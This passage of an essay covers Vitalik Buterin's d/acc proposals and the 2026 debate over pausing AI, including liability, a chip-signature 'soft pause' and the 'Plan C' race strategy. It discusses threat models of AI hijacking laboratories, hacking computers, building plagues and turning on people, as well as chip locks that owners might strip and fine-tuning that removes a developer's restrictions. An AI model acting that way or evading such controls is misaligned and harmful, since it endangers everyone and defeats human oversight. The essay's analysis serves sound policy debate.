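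Buterin gives no calculation, but a simple one shows what his story requires. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Let *R*₀ be that number without precautions, *f* the share of transmission that filtering removes, *c* the share of people who comply, and *e* the proportion by which complying reduces a person's part in spreading the virus. Then

*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *c* × *e*).

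The scenario gives only *c*, which is 0.6. If *R*₀ is 4, filtering removes half of transmission, and *e* is 0.9, then *R* is 4 × 0.5 × 0.46, or 0.92, and the epidemic shrinks.

The outbreak shrinks slowly, though. If 10,000 people caught the virus in the first round of infections and each round took five days, about 3,700 would still catch it in the round two months later. If filtering removed three quarters of transmission, *R* would be 0.46, and only about one person would catch it in that round.

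Even if complying worked perfectly, the other 40 percent would keep infecting one another, so filtering alone has to bring the reproduction number below 2.5. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin described a much worse plague with an *R*₀ of 18, and thought filtering might cut that to nine or less. At nine, each case would still infect an average of 3.6 people (9 × 0.4), so the plague would keep growing until people had vaccines or much better filters.

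### One AI project, many, or a merger

Buterin admits that none of this settles what to do about superintelligence. Many who fear it want a single international project to build it carefully. He thinks such a project would become a world government in practice, and that people do not trust any particular body with so much power. When he wrote the essay, OpenAI's small board had just dismissed its chief executive, refused to explain its reasons, and lost the support of the staff.

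As evidence of this distrust, he cites nine polls he ran on three social media platforms. They asked whether people would rather let one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. Depending on the poll, the body was a company, a government or a multinational organization. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, and in seven the margin was at least two to one.

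Chance is unlikely to explain why delay won all nine polls. If opinion had been evenly split, that would happen about once in 500 tries. But Nielsen pointed out that people who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so they would naturally dislike central control. Asking similar people nine times does not correct for that, and the polls offered only two options. The results cannot show what the public wants, but they do suggest that many technology enthusiasts would accept a long delay to avoid a monopoly.

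Opponents of a single AI project often want many companies and countries to build AIs, so that none can dominate. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last, and thinks that even if it did, people would still be the AIs' pets. Ethereum's community has tried to stop any one program from running most of its network, and it took deliberate effort to cut the leading program's share from above 70 percent to under 45. The gap between AIs that improve themselves could grow much faster. Suppose two of them start at 1.1 and 1 on some scale of ability. If both grow at the same percentage rate, the leader stays 10 percent ahead, but if each one's percentage rate rises in proportion to its ability, the leader reaches 110 when the other has reached only 10.

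Buterin would rather develop AI as tools that people steer. For example, an artist would correct a drawing program many times as it worked, instead of typing one request. Later, brain-computer interfaces would speed up communication between people and AI, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers, so that the superintelligence would be partly human. Buterin thinks constant human feedback would make AI safer. He also likes that this approach gives engineers something to build, while safety advocates mostly tell them to stop.

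Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, compared merging humans with AI to building an aircraft around a live bird, which would only slow the aircraft down. Buterin replied that intelligence is harder to specify than flight, and that developers already build AI out of human writing. That explains why people are useful to AI now. But Buterin's own argument against human command was that competition rewards whoever hands decisions to machines, and the same competition would reward machines with no human part. He acknowledged this as a real fear.

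### The reception and the objections

Wiblin believed that Buterin's essay was the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns of extinction, had ever shared approvingly. Buterin thought the essay had appealed to both camps because he took the danger of a totalitarian world government as seriously as extinction. Wiblin suggested a more cynical explanation, that Buterin had told each side it was right without saying which concern should decide policy. Buterin answered that he could do more by influencing what people choose to build than by trying only to speed up or slow down development. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First created a program for defensive technology companies, with an option to invest $250,000 in each.

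People can adopt a popular label without changing much of what they do. Buterin said that when he recommends a goal, people in Ethereum change their behavior by perhaps 10 percent and otherwise redescribe what they were already doing. Even people acting in good faith will struggle to sort technologies into offensive and defensive. Nielsen noted that many nuclear powers call their weapons defensive, and that a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though this does not make the vaccine offensive. Buterin defends the distinction by arguing that "freedom" also has blurry edges and is still a useful idea. His argument works for clear cases such as air filters, but it helps less with general-purpose AI, because attackers and defenders can use the same model to find software flaws.

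Nielsen also asked who would pay. Smith's argument about inventors applies to safety too, because a neighbor's clean air or secure computer benefits people who paid nothing for it. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if the makers of Covid vaccines had earned ten times the profit. In the sequel, Buterin proposed "deep funding", which helps divide money for public goods well but does not raise it. Jurors compare pairs of projects, and AI models extend their judgments to thousands more.

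AI safety readers objected that smog and ozone loss built up over years while people responded, but superintelligence might allow no second try. Buterin's own account of extinction implies the same. The environmental record therefore supports his claim that effort matters, but it is a poor guide to whether AI would leave time for that effort. Nielsen had a similar worry about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilization and almost anyone could make once they knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if any do, he sees no protection except never learning them.

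Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work on cryptography, feared that AI favors offense because it will speed up research in many fields at once, and a single field where attackers have the advantage could cause a catastrophe. Buterin replied that fields that favor defense can offset those that favor offense. Although cannons defeated castles, he thought it unclear whether physical warfare favors attackers more today than it did 1,000 years ago.

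Buterin's reply applies better to wars than to extinction, because a single successful attempt is enough to cause extinction. Suppose AI had five independent ways to destroy humanity, each with a 2 percent chance of succeeding. The total risk would be about 9.6 percent, and perfect defenses against two of them would still leave a risk of about 5.9 percent from the other three. His reply is stronger if the routes overlap. An AI that could not hack computers might also find it harder to get a laboratory to make a virus, so good cybersecurity could block several routes at once.

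### Cyber defense in 2026

Buterin's clearest argument that defense would eventually win was about computer security. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone had an AI that could find any bug, developers would run it before releasing their code, and attackers with the same AI would find nothing left to exploit.

AI is making part of this feasible through formal verification, writing a machine-checked proof that a program cannot fail in a specified way. Experts once spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel. Galois, a formal verification company, argued in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI models are now good enough at mathematics to automate the hardest parts of the work, and that security might then no longer depend on racing to patch each new flaw. Kleppmann (2025) had explained in *Prediction* that the work suits AI because a small, verified program checks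 every proof and rejects the invalid ones, so a model's mistakes do no harm.

A formal proof covers only the property someone specified, so people still have to choose the right property. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* rated widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines of code as the lower-risk targets for verification and recommended other measures for larger programs.

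Defenders were still racing to patch software in October 2026, when PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. An estimated 70 percent of websites use the PHP programming language, and the flaws let attackers run their own code on a server. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reported that technical details leaked before the fixes of October 21. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to October 17 and reported mass activity soon after the release. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gave a less alarming account of the results. Both accounts can be right if most of the attempts failed.

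Better bug finding would not have been enough, because a small team of maintainers had known of the problem for two years, according to Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reported that another flaw reopened the same attack path in November. Buterin's argument works best for new code, which developers can check before anyone depends on it. When software is already in use, a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, and every server stays exposed until somebody updates it.

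Cryptography raises a separate difficulty, because a program can be free of bugs and still rely on mathematics that somebody later breaks. Buterin builds much of d/acc on cryptography, including zero-knowledge proofs. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate US standard for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and published the method in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. SIKE had been under public review since 2017, yet the attack took about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure, and it never became a standard, so the discovery helped defenders. But an attacker who found a similar weakness in a standard already in use could keep it secret.

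## From short timelines to the dispute over Plan C, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2024, d/acc had a following. Buterin had defended it at length in his interview with 80,000 Hours, and that fall Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, included a full day on it, with speakers on each kind of defense and on brain technology. In *d/acc*, the sequel he published on January 5, 2025, he welcomed the interest people from different fields had taken in one another's work. He also answered the criticism he found most compelling, from the AI safety community.

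### Too little time for defense

These critics granted that Buterin's defenses would be worth building if strong AI were 50 years away. They thought superintelligence was more likely about six years away, with AI matching humans at most mental work in three. They argued that engineers could not refit the world's buildings and rewrite its software that quickly, so someone would also have to slow the dangerous work through strict laws that powerful people would resent.

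Buterin conceded that in 2023 he had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He now asked which rules he would support if the danger were high and perhaps five years away.

Buterin doubted that the best-known proposal, California's SB 1047 of 2024, would have stayed effective. The bill would have required developers to take safety-testing measures before releasing models that cost over $100 million to train. Many opponents called it a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed because the bill exempted all but the most powerful models, but he thought its cost threshold was already failing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model, V3, for about $6 million. He also thought militaries would be the most likely cause of a disaster, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

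### Who should pay for the harm

Buterin's milder proposal was legal liability, which lets people sue whoever caused them harm. Liability doesn't require lawmakers to predict which technology will be dangerous, so it stays useful longer than a threshold. He compared four groups that might have to pay damages.

| Who pays | What they would have reason to do | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Choose AI that does what they ask | Often not, and some are anonymous |
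| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | Watch how customers use it | Usually, but an open model may have no deployer |
| Developers | Build safer models | Usually, but they lose control of an open model once they release it |
| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks | Secure their computers and laboratories | Buterin expects so |

He liked user liability best because it would push companies toward tools that check in with a person and away from AI that acts alone. He argued that even if many users are too poor to sue, a developer's average customer is not, and would want assurance before buying. But he accepted that somebody with money has to be liable too.

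His most original idea is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable. A laboratory that could be sued after an AI took over its machines would invest in security, and thousands of owners would each decide how to do it. But the rule would also punish victims, since a small clinic can't hold off an attacker that defeats governments. Fear of lawsuits might also drive the clinic to move its computing to one of a few giant cloud companies, which would concentrate power.

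Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. After human extinction, no one would be left to sue. Buterin acknowledged that courts cannot hold militaries liable either.

### A pause that stops everyone or no one

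If liability proved too weak, Buterin would add a soft pause, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years in an emergency. Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it run only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip in the world, so officials could not exempt an army's machines, whereas a shutdown by law would invite such exemptions.

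He chose 90 to 99 percent so that nobody would need to put kill switches in consumer laptops or coerce small countries. He thought a tenfold to hundredfold cut could still decide whether people won a fast struggle against a runaway AI. He defended the length by arguing that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency.

Better software would gradually undo the cut. If it reduced the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds each year, developers would make up for a tenfold cut in about two years and a hundredfold one in about four. These are roughly the fastest possible recovery times, since researchers also need computing power to improve the software. Such a pause could therefore plausibly last one or two years, but a much longer one would need further measures.

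Chips already in use are a bigger obstacle because they lack the component. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, the old chips would still supply more than a tenth of the total for over three years and more than a hundredth for over six. Retiring old chips early would help, but governments would still have to start years before the emergency, and the critics Buterin was answering thought only about six years were left.

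The scheme also creates the kind of authority Buterin usually distrusts. Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and could demand concessions for its signature. In the scheme's favor, the bodies could halt the machines but not direct them. But once hospitals and power grids depended on AI, people would die if it were halted, and the signers might wait too long to act. Owners might also try to remove the lock from their chips, which is why Buterin wanted random inspections.

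Buterin called both liability and the soft pause imperfect stopgaps. He wrote that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He wanted to use the extra time to build defenses against an AI that hacked computers, made a plague or manipulated people.

### Buterin's positions in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, describes superintelligence arriving within a few years. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objected that July that the scenario gives its AI astonishing technology while human defenses barely improve. He argued that a world that could cure most diseases should also be much better at stopping a plague. His objection is strong if many independent people control the new medicine, but weaker if, as in the scenario, people have left most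 of the work to the AI that turns on them. Buterin still thought slower progress would be safer.

Buterin warned in March 2026 that "AI safety" could become a tool of dominance, and he has also supported slowing the construction of data centers. These positions are compatible because slower construction would hold back every company, while he objected to using safety as a reason for some to rule others. He had made the same distinction in 2025 when discussing Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits. Buterin thought this combined the flaws of a race with those of centralization, and wrote that if the world has to limit anyone, it should limit everyone equally.

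### Alexander's case against stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, began the dispute around the start of November 2026 with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his three-part definition. Companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees, including those who work on safety, should quit. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI whatever its rivals do. Alexander adds that supporters of SURA have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

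In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, he had complained that debates about pausing AI kept stalling on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. He wants governments to agree on a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks they probably won't. He thinks people should therefore prepare for Plan C, in which safety-minded companies build a lead and use it to make their AI safe before rivals catch up.

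As Mowshowitz summarizes the argument, much of humanity's chance of survival lies in worlds where Plan A fails. In those worlds, Plan C depends on companies having staff who take the danger seriously, and SURA would leave the companies without them. Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to people who believe some combination of four things: that Plan C is nearly hopeless, that racing is wrong whatever its results, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. He suspects SURA would hurt even Plan A.

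Whether SURA is worth the risk to Plan C depends mostly on humanity's odds of surviving without a global pause, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a pause has a 10 percent chance, and the odds of survival are 90 percent with one and 50 percent without. If SURA raised the chance of a pause to 15 percent, it would add 2 percentage points to the overall odds of survival (0.05 × 0.4). That gain would vanish if SURA also lowered the odds without a pause by about 2.4 points, because there would still be an 85 percent chance of no pause. Now suppose the odds without a pause are only 10 percent. The gain doubles to 4 points, and SURA would have to cut Plan C's odds of survival by almost half to cancel it. People who think Plan C is nearly hopeless therefore have good reason to risk damaging it.

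Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that Plan A is best and that Plan C matters if it fails, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that SURA harms Plan C. He thinks a few more resignations might help both plans, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to be good even for Plan C. For example, a company losing staff over safety might work harder on safety to keep the rest. He also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

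In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander's definition leaves out the most defensible kind of unilateral pause. A company could stop training more capable models, move the staff to safety and products, and start again if nobody followed. Alexander had suggested that a deal to pause together must be easier to get than a pause alone. Irving disagrees, because a company can define its own pause to suit its teams, while a conditional deal requires it to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions.

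Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sided with Alexander. He argued that safety takes time and money, which only a company with a lead and some market power can spare. If the leaders stopped, their competitors would catch up and take greater risks to stay level. Decker disclosed that Mechanize, a company hiring software engineers, had sponsored the post, and said his views were independent of it. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. If he is right, a company that paused briefly now would have time to reverse its decision.

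### Buterin's answer and the golden rule

Buterin published *Contra Scott on SURA* on November 28, 2026, and expressed only "medium confidence" in it. He counts Alexander among his five greatest heroes and argues from Alexander's earlier writing. He also uses a narrower definition of SURA, in which people who think their AI company is reckless should leave and explain why to the press and to governments. This definition doesn't cover what a company or a country should do, so some of Alexander's objections don't apply to it.

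He describes Plan C in four steps:

1. Safety-minded companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Buterin grants that Plan C makes sense to the people inside it. But he sees little practical difference between it and cruder calls for America to dominate AI, because in both cases a group decides that it is the good side and builds the dangerous technology first.

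In the 2010s, Alexander praised what he called asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for both. Buterin combines this idea with the golden rule and asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks most conflicts are between sides that both sincerely believe they are just, so following a rule that the just side should win leads to ruin. In his view, AI thinkers around San Francisco have turned from building large coalitions to backing small ones.

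A crude version of Plan C has trouble with the test. If everyone who feels trustworthy should race for the lead, a Chinese company can follow the rule as sincerely as an American one, and the result is the race that both fear. SURA has trouble with the test too. Alexander worries that if everyone who thought AI recklessly dangerous quit, the people who saw no danger would build it. This problem arises even when everyone obeys the rule.

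Alexander's rule is to seek a mutual pause and to race only if that fails. If everyone followed it and could tell that the others meant to stop, nobody would race. The golden rule by itself therefore does not decide between Alexander and Buterin. Buterin's criticism is stronger on the more important question of whether rivals can trust one another. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported his concern that Plan C would breed mistrust among the safety-focused companies themselves. Each would be giving up the chance to build the AI that shapes the future, just when that chance was closest. If four companies had to pause and each had an independent 80 percent chance of keeping its word, all four would do so only 41 percent of the time.

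### How long a lead would have to last

Plan C also requires a lead long enough to solve the problem. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) attributes a similar plan to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and expects the company to have less than a month of lead to use.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. This is a unilateral stop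 with a plan for what comes next, so Alexander's definition of SURA doesn't cover it.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered Buterin on X within days. He repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause among governments and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that the companies might not manage it. But he denied that people who fail to get a fair bargain should press the better side to surrender. He wrote that he hates war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and that he wants a world without nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to disarm alone.

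In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quoted this part of the reply on December 3 and offered other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and some citizens arm themselves to do it first, promising to restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, someone works at a safety company that starts to build a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's.

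Alexander's examples assume that the better side's victory would be good. Ukraine's weapons do not endanger Ukraine, but an AI that nobody can control would endanger everyone, including the company that built it. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, but a country can deter its enemies without firing them, while Plan C ends with the release of the AI. Pace's Mexican example has the opposite flaw because it involves a government that has already stopped the worse group, and no government has yet stopped the AI companies that Alexander fears most. The doomsday device is a better analogy for an employee's choice, and in that case the right choice depends on whether the employee's work makes the device less likely to go off.

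### Whether open weights belong in d/acc

Buterin also defends the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American companies accuse some Chinese makers of "distillation attacks", meaning training their models on the answers of American models. Buterin finds it hard to take the label seriously. He writes that people who expect AI to be as important as the industrial revolution will naturally want all of humanity to share it.

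People in Washington were already discussing a ban on Chinese models by July, when Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while trying to outlaw everything that makes the models good. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asked whether a government could carry out such a ban.

Open weights clearly serve the decentralized half of d/acc. No company can cut off a hospital that runs its own model, and a small software project can search its code for flaws without anyone's permission. The defensive half is harder to satisfy because a general-purpose model also helps attackers, which makes it a symmetric weapon in Alexander's terms. Buterin complained in 2025 that enthusiasts for "decentralized AI" paid too little attention to defense.

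The danger varies by field. In computer security, defenders can use a new model to find and fix flaws, and each fix lasts. In biology, an attacker may need to succeed only once, while defenders need months to make vaccines and years to install air filters. Nobody can recall a released model, and Buterin admits that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can make it do things its developer had disallowed. His liability scheme might make this worse, because it would put the heaviest duties on companies that keep control of their models, and a company could shed some of those duties by giving a dangerous model away.

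Buterin recognizes that the case for openness depends on how near superintelligence is. He ends the essay with what he would do if he feared superintelligence more and trusted open weights less. One of his proposals is to split a model's weights among several jurisdictions, presumably so that none could run the model without the others. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also lists international oversight and cryptographic checks.

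Developers could instead give a new model to defenders some months before publishing its weights. That would keep much of the benefit of openness and give people time to patch software, though it would help less against biological threats. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as a defender and when to publish the weights.
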